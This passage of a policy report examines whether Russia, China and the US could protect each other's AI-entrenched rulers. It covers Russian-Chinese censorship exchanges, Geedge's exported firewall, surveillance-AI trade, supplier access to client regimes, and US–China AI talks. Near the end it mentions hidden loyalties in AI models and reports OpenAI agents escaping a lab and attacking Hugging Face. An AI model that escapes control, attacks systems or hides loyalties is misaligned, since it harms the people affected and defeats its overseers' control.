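Even so, great powers have traded exiles, as Stalin did when he handed German communists to Hitler under the 1939 pact. Stalin gave up very little and gained no protection in return. Neither ruler was entrenched by AI, but rulers who were would give up just as little by trading exiles. They could do so for years while each kept back the one or two who might replace the other ruler.

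## How far Russia and China share censorship and surveillance technology

Sharing censorship and surveillance systems would be a much bigger step for a ruler than handing over an exile, because those systems help keep him in power. Two great powers that shared them would be some way towards a cartel. Russian and Chinese officials have compared methods, but it is harder to find out how much either side learned, and each has reasons to keep the other from gaining control of its systems.

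### Two ways to censor a country

China began filtering foreign internet traffic in the late 1990s, when only a few million of its people were online. A handful of state-owned companies run nearly all the links between Chinese networks and the rest of the world, so the authorities could put filters at a small number of gateways. Outsiders call these systems the Great Firewall. They blocked many foreign services early on, and Chinese companies built replacements that answer to the Party.

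Russia's internet, unlike China's, developed with thousands of private operators and many foreign connections. For years the regulator, Roskomnadzor, sent operators a list of banned sites and relied on them to do the blocking. In 2018 it tried to block Telegram, a messaging app that had not given the government its encryption keys. Telegram kept moving to new addresses on Amazon's and Google's servers. Roskomnadzor blocked millions of the two companies' addresses, which broke online shops and games while Telegram mostly kept working.

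A 2019 law requires every operator to install filtering boxes, known in Russia as TSPU, which Roskomnadzor controls centrally. The boxes use deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through them and can recognise an app by the pattern of its traffic. The early filtering rules were imprecise. When Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter in March 2021, it also slowed Microsoft's website, because "microsoft.com" contains "t.co", the address Twitter uses for short links.

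| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| When central filtering began | Late 1990s, with few people online | After the 2019 law, with most people online |
| Where the filters sit | Mainly at a few state-run gateways | Inside the networks of private operators |
| Main messaging apps | WeChat, which is Chinese, since the early 2010s | WhatsApp and Telegram, until the state began restricting them in 2025 |

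### Russia's controls in 2026

Roskomnadzor can now do much of what it failed to do in 2018. It blocked calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025 and began slowing down all of Telegram in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Russian media then reported a plan to block Telegram completely from April. Antipov (2026) reported in *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты* ("Proxies for Telegram last only minutes") that by late November the relay servers people use to reach the app were failing almost as soon as they appeared. The filters could pick out individual connections without disrupting the rest of the network.

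The Russian government is steering people towards Max, a messenger that the Russian company VK launched in March 2025. Phones sold in Russia must come with it, and schools have had to move their messages to it. Human Rights Watch reported that Max had 77.5 million monthly users by February 2026, compared with 95.7 million for Telegram and 80.3 million for WhatsApp. In July the big mobile carriers agreed to stop charging for the data Max uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

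Many Russians comply only partly. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in Moscow who chats with friends abroad on WhatsApp through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides her location. She turns the VPN off to buy train tickets, because the railway's website blocks VPN users, and keeps a second phone for messages from clients.

Russia also shuts down mobile internet, usually citing the threat of Ukrainian drones. Since September 2025 it has kept a list of approved services that keep working during the shutdowns. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November 2026 that the list had about 900 entries and was close to the limit of what operators could handle, Kommersant reported. Max is on the list, and the security service, the FSB, has a say in what else is added, according to the magazine Expert. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing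 works’* (2026) reports that people have gone back to cash and paper maps, and that pro-war reporters and regional governors, who rarely criticise the state, have complained.

China cut off most of Xinjiang's internet for ten months after riots there in 2009, but it seldom needs such measures nationally, because most people already use domestic services. Russia is trying to move its people onto domestic services after they have spent two decades using foreign ones. It therefore has more to learn from China than the reverse, and the leaked records suggest that its officials knew this.

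### What Moscow asked for and what it got

RFE/RL's April 2023 report *Leaked Files Show China And Russia Sharing Tactics On Internet Control, Censorship* described documents and recordings from two closed meetings between Roskomnadzor and its Chinese counterpart, the Cyberspace Administration of China. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the United States government, says it verified the material.

At the first meeting, in Moscow in July 2017, Roskomnadzor's head, Aleksandr Zharov, asked how China controlled online media, bloggers, messaging apps and VPNs. He also asked to send specialists to China to study the Great Firewall, and invited Chinese specialists to study Russia's blocking system. The Chinese wanted to know how Russia had handled coverage of the protests that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had organised that March.

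Zharov told them that Russia had let some of the protests go ahead because enthusiasm would fade within a few days and public support for Putin was around 89%. But RFE/RL found that a state-owned pollster had put Putin's approval at about 81% and trust in him at just under 50%. Roskomnadzor's monitoring also showed that interest in Navalny's film about corruption had taken nearly four months to decline. If an official will exaggerate his president's support to friendly visitors, rulers in a cartel could not count on one another for honest warnings that a regime was weakening.

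The second meeting took place in July 2019. The Moscow Times' *Chinese and Russian Cyber Watchdogs Meet in Moscow* (2019), a Reuters story, reported it at the time and said that the Chinese delegation was also due to visit the Russian technology companies Yandex and Kaspersky. According to RFE/RL, Zharov brought up the failure to block Telegram and asked how China dealt with people who got around its blocks. The Russian side also asked how China used AI to find banned content. That October the two regulators signed an agreement to counter the spread of "forbidden information".

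RFE/RL's files do not record the Chinese answer about AI or the outcome of the request to study the Great Firewall. Roskomnadzor did later use neural networks to look for posts that insulted Putin or called for protests. But The Bell, a Russian business publication, found in a separate leak that a Roskomnadzor unit had used a Yandex platform to train such systems. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who has written a history of Russian internet control, thinks the Russians learned something from the Chinese about building a more sophisticated system. Russia's filtering did improve after the meetings, but it would probably have improved after the 2019 law anyway.

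China appears to have got even less. In December 2019 it sent Roskomnadzor three letters asking it to block material in Russia under the new agreement. The list included a BBC story about a campaign to improve China's toilets, instructions for getting past the Great Firewall, a video of an apparently Uyghur couple dancing, and a blog post about Xi Jinping's supposed back injury that fewer than 4,000 people had read. Blocking these would have been an easy favour, but more than three years later the links still worked in Russia. RFE/RL doesn't know how Roskomnadzor replied, so the requests may have been lost in the bureaucracy, but neither side seems to have enforced the agreement.

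### The Geedge leak

China has gone much further with weaker states. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company founded in 2018, sells governments a filtering system that resembles the Great Firewall. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, whom Chinese media call the father of the Great Firewall, and many of its engineers came from MESA Lab at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. InterSecLab, a research group that studies digital threats to civil society, worked for months with journalists and human rights organisations to examine more than 100,000 of the company's internal documents. In September 2025 hackers published the whole leak, which Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, puts at about 600 gigabytes.

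InterSecLab found that Geedge had contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. Russia is not among the named clients. Its main product is a device that telephone and internet companies install in their networks, where it can scan or block almost all of a country's traffic. Other software lets security agencies search the results, for instance to see who uses a VPN. In Xinjiang, Geedge has tested a tool that maps a person's relationships from his contacts, online groups and apps, and another that sends an alert when he changes his SIM card or enters a particular area.

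Myanmar's generals began using the system in 2023, two years after their coup, and blocked 55 apps with it, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). In Pakistan, the Chinese company Geedge replaced Sandvine, a Canadian company that left under pressure from American sanctions, and built on its equipment. Pakistan's experience suggests that a regime need not lose its surveillance capability for long when a supplier leaves, if another is willing to replace it.

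Tong and Cai (2025), in *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*, note that Geedge's customers choose what to block through a simple interface, while the company updates the underlying system from China. Geedge also combines the addresses of VPN servers found by all its customers, so a server that Pakistan identifies can soon be on Myanmar's block list. This is probably the closest existing thing to a common defence among autocracies, since each customer benefits from what the others find. But a single company runs it, and the customers deal with that company rather than with one another. Tong and Cai found no explicit orders from the Chinese state in the leak, although the state lab and the company worked so closely together that they are hard to separate.

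### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

Geedge is one company, and leaks do not give a representative sample. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) is broader, covering 1,636 international sales of facial-recognition AI between 2008 and 2021, collected from company websites and news reports. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Because rich countries buy more of everything, the study compares this trade with trade in other advanced goods, such as robots, and controls for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller.

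The table gives their main estimates. The last column gives the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. "Less democratic" covers both autocracies and weak democracies.

| What Beraja and colleagues estimated | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood that China sells surveillance AI to a given country, compared with other exporters and other advanced goods | +47 percentage points | 3 |
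| Extra likelihood that China sells it to a less democratic country, compared with a mature democracy and other advanced goods | +22 points | 10 |
| The same comparison for American sales | −1.5 points | 8 |
| Extra likelihood that a less democratic country buys from China in a year when unrest is one standard deviation higher | +7 to +10 points | 4 to 5 |

Buyers did not stock up before the unrest or keep buying more afterwards, and American sales did not rise in the same way, so governments seem to want Chinese systems when they feel threatened. Among less democratic countries, those that bought most from China in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the cameras caused this. American sales were associated with a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is much less certain. A government that is tightening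 control may buy cameras wherever it can.

Companies announced most of these deals themselves, and Beraja and colleagues know the price of only about one in twenty. Their data also stop in 2021, before language models made it much easier to search what cameras and phone networks collect. They found that countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. This makes the trade look more like business than patronage, although they could not tell whether Beijing subsidised the exports. They also found that countries with no AI investment of their own bought more from China. By that measure, a great power with its own engineers would be among the least likely customers.

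### Why Russia wants its own systems

Russia has spent heavily on filtering equipment of its own design, which is installed at its internet operators. In 2024 Roskomnadzor planned to spend 60 billion roubles over five years on internet control, four-fifths of it on upgrading this equipment, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Ramps Up Internet Censorship*. The draft federal budget for 2027 to 2029 sets aside almost as much for filtering over three years, the Ukrainian outlet UA.NEWS reported, citing Forbes. That would raise annual spending from about 12 billion roubles to almost 20 billion, if the two figures cover the same work.

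Buying a finished system from China might well have been quicker, but Soldatov told RFE/RL that parts of Russia's intelligence services were suspicious of letting the Chinese into the country's domestic affairs. In June 2025 The New York Times reported on a leaked FSB planning document that called China an "enemy" and described a tense intelligence battle between the two countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2025). The FSB had set up a counterintelligence programme called Entente-4 to limit Chinese spying after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to the document, Chinese agents were trying to recruit Russian academics, journalists and arms-makers, and were spying on Russia's war in Ukraine and its presence in the Arctic.

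A cybercrime group called Ares Leaks obtained the eight-page document, which the FSB probably wrote in late 2023 or early 2024, according to Firstpost. Six Western intelligence agencies judged it genuine. International Intrigue's *China Spying on Russia?* points out that nobody knows how Ares Leaks got it, and that one possible source is Western spies, who would gain from a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. There is also other evidence of the spying. Cybersecurity experts told the newspaper that Chinese hackers had regularly attacked Russian government agencies and defence companies, especially since May 2022, Komersant Ukrainian (2025) reported.

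China's reported spying on Russia took place while Putin and Xi were publicly promising to resist outside interference together. Most of it seems aimed at military technology, so it doesn't show that China wants to unseat Putin. But the FSB would have to assume that anyone who steals Russia's missile designs would also want the FSB's files on the Russian elite.

### How a supplier gets a way into the regime

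A country's internet filters process nearly all its traffic, and its camera networks record where its officials go. A foreign power that broke into these systems could use them to aid a coup, and a supplier would not need to break in. If members of a pact to protect rulers from subversion shared these tools, each supplier would gain an effective way to subvert its customers.

Geedge's customers have accepted the risk of relying on a foreign supplier. Its employees in China manage the systems remotely, according to Global Voices, and the company has shared data on its clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab. It has also used licensing software to limit how long clients can use its products, though the software's maker, a subsidiary of the French firm Thales, says Geedge's products can work without it. Soviet advisers and secret police officers had to live in the client states where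 they worked. A Chinese engineer can have comparable access from Beijing, and the client may find him harder to monitor.

A supplier can spy through the equipment it sells even when the buyer is friendly. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and rigged the machines so they could read the customers' messages. The buyers included Iran and several Latin American military regimes, some of them on good terms with Washington. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they were suspicious of the company's Western ties. They could also build machines as good themselves, which small states could not.

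A secure ruler would be especially reluctant to buy a foreign surveillance system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a system halves the yearly risk that a ruler's own people will overthrow him, but gives the supplier a 1% chance each year of unseating him. A ruler who faces a 10% risk at home would cut his total risk to about 6%, so he should buy. An entrenched ruler who faces a 1% risk at home would raise his total risk to about 1.5%, so he should refuse. The break-even point is a 2% risk at home. Putin and Xi have each held power for well over a decade, but neither yet has the automated force that would make him entrenched in the sense used here, and outsiders can only guess at their risks. The example suggests that rulers would have less reason to share these systems as AI made their rule more secure.

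The supplier runs a risk too. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of Geedge's filter from the leaked code and found quirks, such as unusual ways of generating random numbers, that let them recognise similar filters in the Great Firewall. Selling a ruler's technology abroad therefore gives foreigners more chances to study the defences he uses at home, and one careless client could expose every country that uses the same code.

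Rulers could limit the danger by sharing only what the other side can check. For example, the recipient of a list of VPN servers can test each address before blocking it. Advice on methods is also fairly safe, and it is most of what Zharov asked for in 2017 and 2019. A supplier could also hand over its source code, so that the buyer could inspect it and run the system without outside help. But VPN developers keep changing their software to get past the filters, so the buyer would need regular updates to keep up and would have to inspect each one. With AI systems, even inspection may not be enough, because testers have trouble finding a hidden loyalty in a model.

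Two great powers might instead supply each other, but each ruler would be tempted to find and remove the other's access before the other did the same. Russia and China have done nothing like this in public. In the cases that have leaked, Russia asked China for advice, and China asked for favours in return. The governments that let Chinese engineers run their filters could never threaten Beijing.

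## Whether US–China agreements on AI guarantee Communist Party rule

The United States could do far more than Russia to unseat the Chinese Communist Party, so an American promise to leave the Party in power would matter more to Beijing than a Russian one. The two governments have discussed AI since 2024, and some writers want any safety deal to include reassurance about the Party's rule. A deal might also protect the Party without mentioning it. Neither country has a ruler entrenched by AI, so the talks show only what governments without that security have been willing to promise.

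### Five meetings

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The White House said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China put its foreign ministry's North America department in charge and seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led for the United States, were more concerned with national security.

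In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It required little change from either, since neither was known to be planning to let AI launch its missiles, but it is still the clearest promise about AI that the two countries have made.

Official talks then stopped. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another round. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart the talks, according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and soybeans but doesn't mention AI.

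Both governments announced the dialogue when Xi came to Washington in September, along with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue seventh of the eight results. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other to serious incidents.

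Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

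This covers much more than the Lima commitment, but it is weaker in form. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) includes only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control.

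### What each side wrote about political systems

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | US officials raised misuse of AI, including by China | Chinese officials objected to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | The same, and Xi's "red lines", which include China's political system |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", with no mention of AI | An AI dialogue, and respect for each other's social systems |
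| Washington, September 2026 | "Respect, fairness and reciprocity", an AI dialogue and an incident channel | The same, but "respect" includes respect for each country's social system |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations, and "joint guardrails" | AI always under human control |

Every reference to political systems in the table comes from the Chinese side. After the May summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained that China understood the new "constructive relationship of strategic stability" to mean that both sides must respect each other's social systems and development paths (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) called the summit's result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

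The White House's wording moved towards China's in September. In May it had written only of fairness and reciprocity, but now it put "respect" first, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. After Xi's visit, Wang said that respect included respecting each country's choice of social system, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). An American document therefore now contains a term that Beijing publicly reads as covering the Party's rule. But the definition is Wang's alone, and in his November speech Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

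The United States made China broader promises than their AI agreements contain, long before the two countries negotiated about AI. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the two governments agreed that countries should not interfere in one another's internal affairs, whatever their social systems. According to Chinese accounts, Biden told Xi more than once that the United States did not seek to change China's system. The Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025 disavowed imposing democratic change on other countries.

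The United States has promised not to interfere in China's internal affairs, but it has not treated such promises as binding. It imposed sanctions after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and in 1996 it began broadcasting to China through a new station, Radio Free Asia. Adding another reference to respect in an AI agreement would probably change little.

The Shenzhen summit produced one text that protects rulers, although it has nothing to do with AI. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi there, and the three issued a declaration whose third clause calls respect for the immunity of state officials "of paramount importance" and says that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, argues that the three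 men agree on little except that they should not have to answer to courts or anyone else.

The peace declaration is the closest the leaders of the United States, China and Russia have come to promising one another protection, but it protects them only from foreign judges. The International Criminal Court's arrest warrant makes it harder for Putin to travel but does little to remove him from power. None of the three countries belongs to the court, so none gave anything up. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

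### How a safety deal could protect the Party

At the Lima meeting that produced the promise on nuclear weapons, Xi gave Biden four red lines that the United States must not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The second and third concern how the Party governs. Beijing has suspended talks over Taiwan before. It halted climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, and nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to it. If Washington came to depend on Chinese warnings about dangerous AI, Beijing could threaten to cut them off whenever an American president criticised its rule, and the president might then keep quiet without having promised to.

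Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner urged Trump in 2025 to seek an AI deal with China and to make clear that the United States did not mean to destabilise Beijing's authority. A government that expects a rival to use superior AI to overthrow it has a strong reason to race and to keep inspectors out. If it believed its rule was safe, it could accept limits on AI more easily. Brundage and Werner's proposal is a non-interference pact in this report's terms, because they didn't ask the United States to help the Party stay in power.

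Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) proposes a similar offer, made from a position of strength. The United States would first build a decisive lead. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would guarantee non-interference in its affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. The offer faces the commitment problem, because the Party would get the guarantee just when the United States had become most able to remove it from power.

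A treaty could also protect both governments without any promise about politics. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computing power used to train any model, move advanced chips into monitored sites and restrict research that might get around the cap. The agreement would leave both governments in place, and neither would need to fear a sudden jump in the other's AI.

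Each government would also depend on the other to enforce the rules at home, so Washington would have a reason to want a stable government in Beijing. If China fell into civil war, thousands of chips could end up in unknown hands. George H. W. Bush had a similar concern about Soviet nuclear weapons and wanted a single government to control them. On 31 July 1991 he signed a treaty in Moscow cutting long-range nuclear weapons, and the next day in Kyiv he warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism". But he did not try to save the Soviet Union when it broke up that December, and his administration worked with the successor states to secure the weapons.

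MIRI's draft could work against a ruler who hoped to entrench himself. Its cap might stop AI development before machines could replace soldiers. The draft would also let members act against a country that built forbidden systems, so a ruler who broke the rules could face foreign attack.

### Why the agreements fall short of a guarantee

The two governments have mostly talked about dangers that would threaten any government. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has named two shared risks. A state could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and AI could help small groups or individuals misuse biology in ways that once required a state laboratory. Preventing a pandemic would help the Party stay in power, but it would help every other government too.

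Washington can sign safety agreements with a government while working against it, as it did in arms control with Moscow. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first agreements limiting nuclear missiles and a statement of principles that included non-interference in internal affairs. US-funded Radio Liberty kept broadcasting to the Soviet Union in Russian. Within three years Congress had tied trade to the right to emigrate, mainly to help Soviet Jews.

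In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but each also wanted the other's system to fail. In June 1982 Ronald Reagan told the British parliament that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history", and three weeks later his negotiators opened new nuclear talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. The CIA soon began sending money and equipment to Solidarity, the banned Polish trade union. The KGB spread the false story that the American military had created AIDS. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union abolishing a whole class of missiles.

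Competition over AI has continued alongside the talks. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should use their strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Global Times' *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-US relationship into action* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. After the summit, Trump said that he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept selling it none, KJZZ reported. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

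Anthropic also wants tighter chip controls to increase the American lead. A larger lead would give Beijing more reason to fear for its rule, whatever the two sides had agreed about accidents. But Aschenbrenner's offer also requires a larger lead, so the chip controls show only that Washington hasn't made a promise to the Party yet and don't rule out a later one.

American promises also depend on who is president. Wang said in May that the new relationship would guide the two countries for "the next three years and beyond", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. His successor could drop an oral understanding without telling anyone. The Party plans to rule long after 2029, so it would probably want a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. It seems unlikely that so many senators would vote to protect Communist rule.

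### American cuts to broadcasting and democracy aid

The United States has recently helped the Party more by cutting its own foreign broadcasting and democracy funding than through anything in the AI texts. On 14 March 2025 Trump ordered the agency that runs Voice of America (VOA), and funds Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, to shrink to the minimum the law allowed. VOA went silent the next day for the first time since 1942. Global Times, a Party newspaper, wrote that Washington had discarded VOA "like a dirty rag". The administration also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had paid for election monitoring and independent media in many countries. It withheld money that Congress had approved for the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation whose grants support Chinese, Uyghur and Tibetan activists. Radio Free Asia laid off most of its staff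 and stopped producing news at the end of October.

Some of the cuts have since been reversed. Judges ordered the administration to restore staff and programmes at VOA, and the endowment sued and recovered much of its money. Congress gave the broadcasters more than $600 million for 2026, about four times what the White House had requested to close them down. Radio Free Asia resumed some broadcasts to China early that year. In November, VOA's Mandarin service reported on the military AI understanding and quoted an analyst who warned that China's army wants AI to act faster than its enemies. The article calls AI "SI", as the administration does.

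Nothing suggests that the cuts were part of a bargain with China. They came while the two countries were raising tariffs on each other, fourteen months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI. They also hit services for Russia, Iran and Cuba. The administration complained of waste and left-wing bias. Beijing isn't known to have made a matching concession.

The reversals show how hard it would be for a president to trade such restraint for Chinese concessions. He could promise Xi to close Radio Free Asia, but Congress and the courts could keep it open. Beijing also has little reason to make concessions for further cuts, because it got the 2025 cuts without making any. If an American ruler had become entrenched, no court or legislature could force him to restart the broadcasts, so his promise to end them would be much more credible. Evidence from East Germany suggests that foreign broadcasts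 endanger a regime less than either side tends to assume.

### What would turn a safety agreement into a guarantee

An agreement to prevent AI misuse could help protect Communist Party rule, depending on how it defined "misuse". Xi called in September for the two countries to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a joint text counted such content as misuse, American companies might have to stop their models from helping Chinese users criticise the Party or evade its censors. The agreement would then be a broad non-interference pact, binding private companies as well as the government.

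The incident channel could become a guarantee of Party rule, because the September announcements don't define an AI incident. As Bessent described it, the channel would carry warnings about serious failures, and it could also prevent false alarms. If Chinese police found an AI agent inside their network, Beijing could ask whether it had escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. But the two governments could also agree to treat a flood of AI-written calls for protest as an incident. Washington would then have to warn Beijing about the Party's opponents, actively helping to keep the Party in power.

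Technical help could also help keep the Communist Party in power, even if an agreement never mentions politics. Sharing tests for hidden loyalties in AI systems would make hospitals and power stations safer, but Chinese police could use the same tests to protect the systems that watch the population. The two governments could limit the help to civilian systems, but neither could easily check how the other used it. Rules to keep dangerous AI away from small groups carry a similar risk, because a government could count an opposition party or an exile organisation as one of those groups.

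The Shenzhen understanding on human control covers only military operations. A similar rule for the police could make rulers less secure, because a person who might refuse would again have to approve each use of force against a crowd. But one loyal officer could approve thousands of drones, so the rule would need to specify how many people must agree and how much force each may authorise. Neither government has publicly proposed such a rule.

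American conduct, especially in a crisis, would be better evidence of a guarantee than the wording of an agreement. The United States would be honouring a guarantee if it passed Beijing the names of officers plotting against Xi, or helped restore a police network that had failed during mass protests. Staying silent about the protests would show only restraint, since a president might do so just to keep the incident channel open.

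The nearest precedent is from 1989. Bush suspended arms sales to China after the killings in Beijing, but a month later he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to see Deng Xiaoping. Bush wanted to preserve the relationship, which he considered vital partly because China was a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The army had already put down the protests by the time Scowcroft arrived, and he reassured Deng but did not offer to help keep the Party in power.
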